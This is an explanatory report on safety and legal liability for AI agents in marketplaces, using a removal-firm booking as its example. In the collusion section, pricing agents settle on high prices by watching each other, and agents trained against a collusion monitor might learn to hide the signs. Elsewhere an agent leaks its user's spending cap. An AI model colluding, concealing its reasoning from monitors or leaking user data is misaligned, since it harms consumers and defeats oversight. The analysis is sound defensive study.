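The framework combines published research with industry interviews. It doesn't test its safeguards together or prescribe a particular set. The interviews suggest that most companies had not reached the harder tiers by mid-2026. Few had deliberately connected agents from different parts of their business, and most agents that dealt with outsiders had narrow tasks.

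### Safeguards for a whole market

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means a system that can do any task people routinely do. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues argue that it might first appear as a network of agents, none of which has that ability alone. Testing each agent separately could then miss what the network can do.

They propose four layers of defence. The market would have restricted connections to the outside world, tamper-resistant records and "circuit breakers" that slow or stop trading when activity rises suddenly. Agents would have to meet minimum standards before entering, including having a reliable way to be shut down. Human and automated overseers would watch for new problems, and law and insurance would provide accountability from outside.

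Several layers of defence are much safer than one only if they fail for different reasons. If each of four independent layers misses 20% of attacks, 0.2⁴ of them get through, or 16 in 10,000. But suppose three of the layers rely on the same language model, and any attack that gets past one gets past all three. The four layers then work like two, and 400 in 10,000 get through. The paper argues for layered defence on the condition that the failures are largely uncorrelated.

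Restricting the market also makes it less useful. Agents in a sealed market can't hire a real removal firm, and every connection to the outside creates a new risk. The researchers suggest starting with narrow markets that are easier to control, and acknowledge that many of the measures still need development. A circuit breaker designed to detect market-wide surges would also probably miss a single fraudulent removal firm.

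### A harmful counterpart

Suppose Pennine Removals is fraudulent. On moving day, its agent reports that the crew has loaded the van and asks for the remaining £850. The household-move agent sees the task marked complete and pays, but no van came. The user has lost £1,150, including the deposit. Every payment was within the mandate, so a spending cap would not have helped.

The mistake was to accept Pennine's own report as evidence. If the money had been held in escrow until the user confirmed delivery, Pennine would have gained nothing by lying. An honest firm would need protection too, because a dishonest customer could refuse to confirm delivery.

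A security deposit from the seller works less well. Suppose victims prove half of all such frauds and the fraudster keeps the £1,150 either way. The fraudster then loses half the deposit on average, so the deposit would have to exceed £2,300 to make the fraud unprofitable. Many honest small firms couldn't afford to tie up that much money for each job.

### Leaked data

The household-move agent might instead send the planner everything it knows, including the address, the inventory, the dates when the flat will be empty and the £1,500 cap. The planner passes the file to Pennine to ask about van sizes. Pennine raises its quote from £1,150 to £1,450, which is still within the mandate, so the agent accepts. The user has paid £300 more because of the leak and may never find out.

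Instructing a model to keep data private does not reliably prevent leaks. Reid and colleagues cite tests by Mireshghallah and colleagues in which models summarising meetings for several people leaked private information roughly 40% of the time, even when explicitly told to protect it.

As with tools, it is safer to limit what each agent receives. The household-move agent can work with placeholders, such as CUSTOMER_ADDRESS, while separate software fills in the real value only for recipients with permission to see it. The agent can also keep its conversations with different firms separate. Even with these measures, it can reveal information through its behaviour. If it immediately accepts every price below £1,500 and rejects every higher price, firms that often deal with it could work out the cap.

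### Collusion between agents

Agents can also raise prices without exchanging a message. Suppose Pennine and Aire Movers each have an agent that sets prices, a move costs either firm £900, and 100 households move each month. If both firms charge £1,000, each gets 50 jobs and makes a monthly profit of £5,000. If both charge £1,200 and no customer drops out, each makes £15,000.

Pennine could undercut Aire at £1,150, take all 100 jobs and earn £25,000, which is £10,000 more than it earns when both charge £1,200. But if Aire's agent responds by returning to £1,000 for good, Pennine earns £5,000 in every later month, £10,000 less than before the cut. The faster Aire responds, the less Pennine gains from cutting its price. Two agents that each try to maximise profit can therefore settle on £1,200 just by watching each other's prices.

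Reid and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, which found that margins rose by roughly 36% in markets with two or three competitors after the stations adopted pricing algorithms. Those algorithms were not language models. Language-model agents have also reached prices above the competitive level in simulations, but simulations are weaker evidence of what the agents would do in a real market.

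A marketplace could look for prices that rise together and suspend the agents involved, but higher diesel prices would produce the same pattern. The marketplace could also read the agents' reasoning for signs of collusion, but if developers then trained the agents to avoid triggering the monitor, the agents might learn to hide the signs. The household-move agent can protect its user somewhat by asking for sealed quotes and including firms outside the marketplace. This helps only if some of those firms set their prices independently.

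### Who is liable when an agent chooses badly

An AI agent is not a legal person, so a claim has to be against a person or company. Most of the relevant law is older than shopping agents, and courts have decided few cases about them.

| Party | What it may have to answer for | Main difficulty for the user |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | Breaking the contract, or misleading statements by its agent | The firm may be insolvent or impossible to find |
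| User | The purchase that the agent made | The seller may be entitled to rely on the deal |
| Developer | False claims about the agent, careless service, hidden payments and some harm from defective software | Proving that a better choice was available and that the developer should have made it |
| Platform | Its own promises, and sometimes sales that it presents as its own | It may be only an intermediary |

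The **supplier** is usually the obvious party to pursue. If Pennine damages the piano through carelessness, it has broken its contract, whichever agent arranged the booking. A firm also can't easily avoid responsibility for what its agent does. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for wrong information from its chatbot and rejected the suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The decision doesn't bind courts in the United States, the UK or the EU.

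The user will often be bound by the agent's purchase. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every US state has adopted, allows two electronic agents to form a contract even if no person reviewed their actions or the terms. In England and Wales, the Law Commission concluded in 2021 that existing contract law could accommodate agreements that run on code. A user who told the agent to spend up to £1,500 would therefore struggle to cancel a £1,450 booking just because a cheaper firm existed. The case is less clear if the agent exceeded the cap, particularly if the seller knew about it.

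A claim against the **developer** depends partly on what the developer promised. In the UK, a business that provides a service to consumers must use reasonable care and skill, and an unfair contract term doesn't bind the consumer. A bad result doesn't prove carelessness, so the user would have to show, for example, that the agent ignored clear warnings about Pennine or that the developer never tested how the agent chooses firms.

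The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers injury, property damage and data loss, but not overpaying. If Pennine broke the piano, the user would still have to connect the damage to a defect in the agent that chose Pennine.

**Platforms** fall between the seller and the developer. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, an online marketplace can lose its usual protection from consumer claims if it leads an average consumer to believe that the marketplace itself supplies the product. A shopping assistant that presents every offer under its own brand therefore runs a greater legal risk than one that clearly names the seller.

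The way the user pays can matter as much as any of these claims. In the UK, a credit card company shares liability with the seller for many purchases priced between £100 and £30,000. If Pennine vanished, the user might recover the money from the card company. That protection is less certain if the agent's developer takes the payment and then pays Pennine, because the card payment no longer goes directly to the supplier.

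### What regulators have said

Authorities in all three jurisdictions hold that a company keeps its duties when it uses AI. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said when announcing a group of cases in 2024 that there is "no AI exemption from the laws on the books". In early 2025 it finalised an order against DoNotPay, which had advertised its chatbot as a "robot lawyer" without testing whether it performed like one. A developer would also need evidence to claim that its agent always finds the best removal firm.

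In March 2026, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) issued guidance telling businesses that they are responsible for how an AI agent deals with consumers, just as they would be for an employee, even if another company supplied the agent. Since April 2025, the CMA has been able to fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for breaking consumer law, without first going to court.

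The European Commission's guidance on unfair commercial practices applies the EU ban on misleading consumers to data-driven selling. If the household-move agent recommended Pennine because of a £40 fee and hid the fee, its developer could face a claim for a misleading omission.

Competition authorities take a similar position. The FTC and the US Justice Department argued in 2024 that competitors can't use an algorithm to fix prices they couldn't lawfully fix themselves. The CMA fined a poster seller in 2016 for taking part in a cartel that used automated repricing software. The Commission's 2023 guidelines treat a pricing algorithm as under the control of the firm that uses it, so the firm is liable for the algorithm's effects.

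These positions apply most clearly when firms agree to collude and use software to do it. If Pennine's and Aire's agents reach £1,200 only by watching each other's prices, there may be no agreement to prove, and the firms might not have broken the law even though customers would pay the same £200 extra.

The consumer statements also deal mainly with companies that use agents to sell things. They give less guidance on an agent that works for a consumer, stays within its mandate and makes a poor choice.

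### Developer liability and user liability

The case for making developers pay for losses is that they are better able than users to find and fix faults. A developer can test its agent on thousands of jobs, while a user sees one result. Suppose a fault costs each of 100,000 users £5, and the developer could fix it for £200,000. The fix would prevent £500,000 of losses, but hardly anyone would sue over £5. A developer that had to compensate everyone would have good reason to make the fix. Developers can also buy insurance and spread the cost of rare, large losses across all their customers.

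Liability matters even more when the developer takes a commission from sellers, as Meta plans to do with Muse. Competition may not correct the resulting bias, because people in Project Deal often didn't notice that a weaker agent had cost them money.

One argument for making users pay for losses is that they set the limits of the agent's mandate. A user who knows that someone else will cover every loss has less reason to set those limits carefully. If the developer had to cover the losses, it would raise its prices, and careful users would pay for careless ones. A volunteer who publishes a free agent might withdraw it.

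Sellers also need to be able to rely on bookings. Pennine may have turned away another customer to keep Friday free, and an honest firm should not lose that income because the user's agent misunderstood the user. This is a good reason to hold the user to the booking, but it doesn't settle whether the developer should compensate the user.

Answering those two questions separately is more convincing than putting the whole loss on one party. Pennine could rely on a booking within the mandate. The user could then claim from the developer if the agent broke a stated limit, concealed a payment or failed in a way that reasonable testing would have caught. The user would bear the loss from a risk they had knowingly accepted, such as choosing the cheapest firm without insurance. An approval click should count as knowing acceptance only if the prompt disclosed the risk.

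Such a division depends on evidence that the developer usually holds, including the list of rejected firms, the messages between agents and its test results, while the user has the invoice. The new EU directive partly addresses this imbalance. Once the claimant has presented a plausible case, a court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence, and can presume that the product was defective if the company doesn't comply. A user whose only loss is an overpriced move can't use that rule, because the directive doesn't cover the loss.
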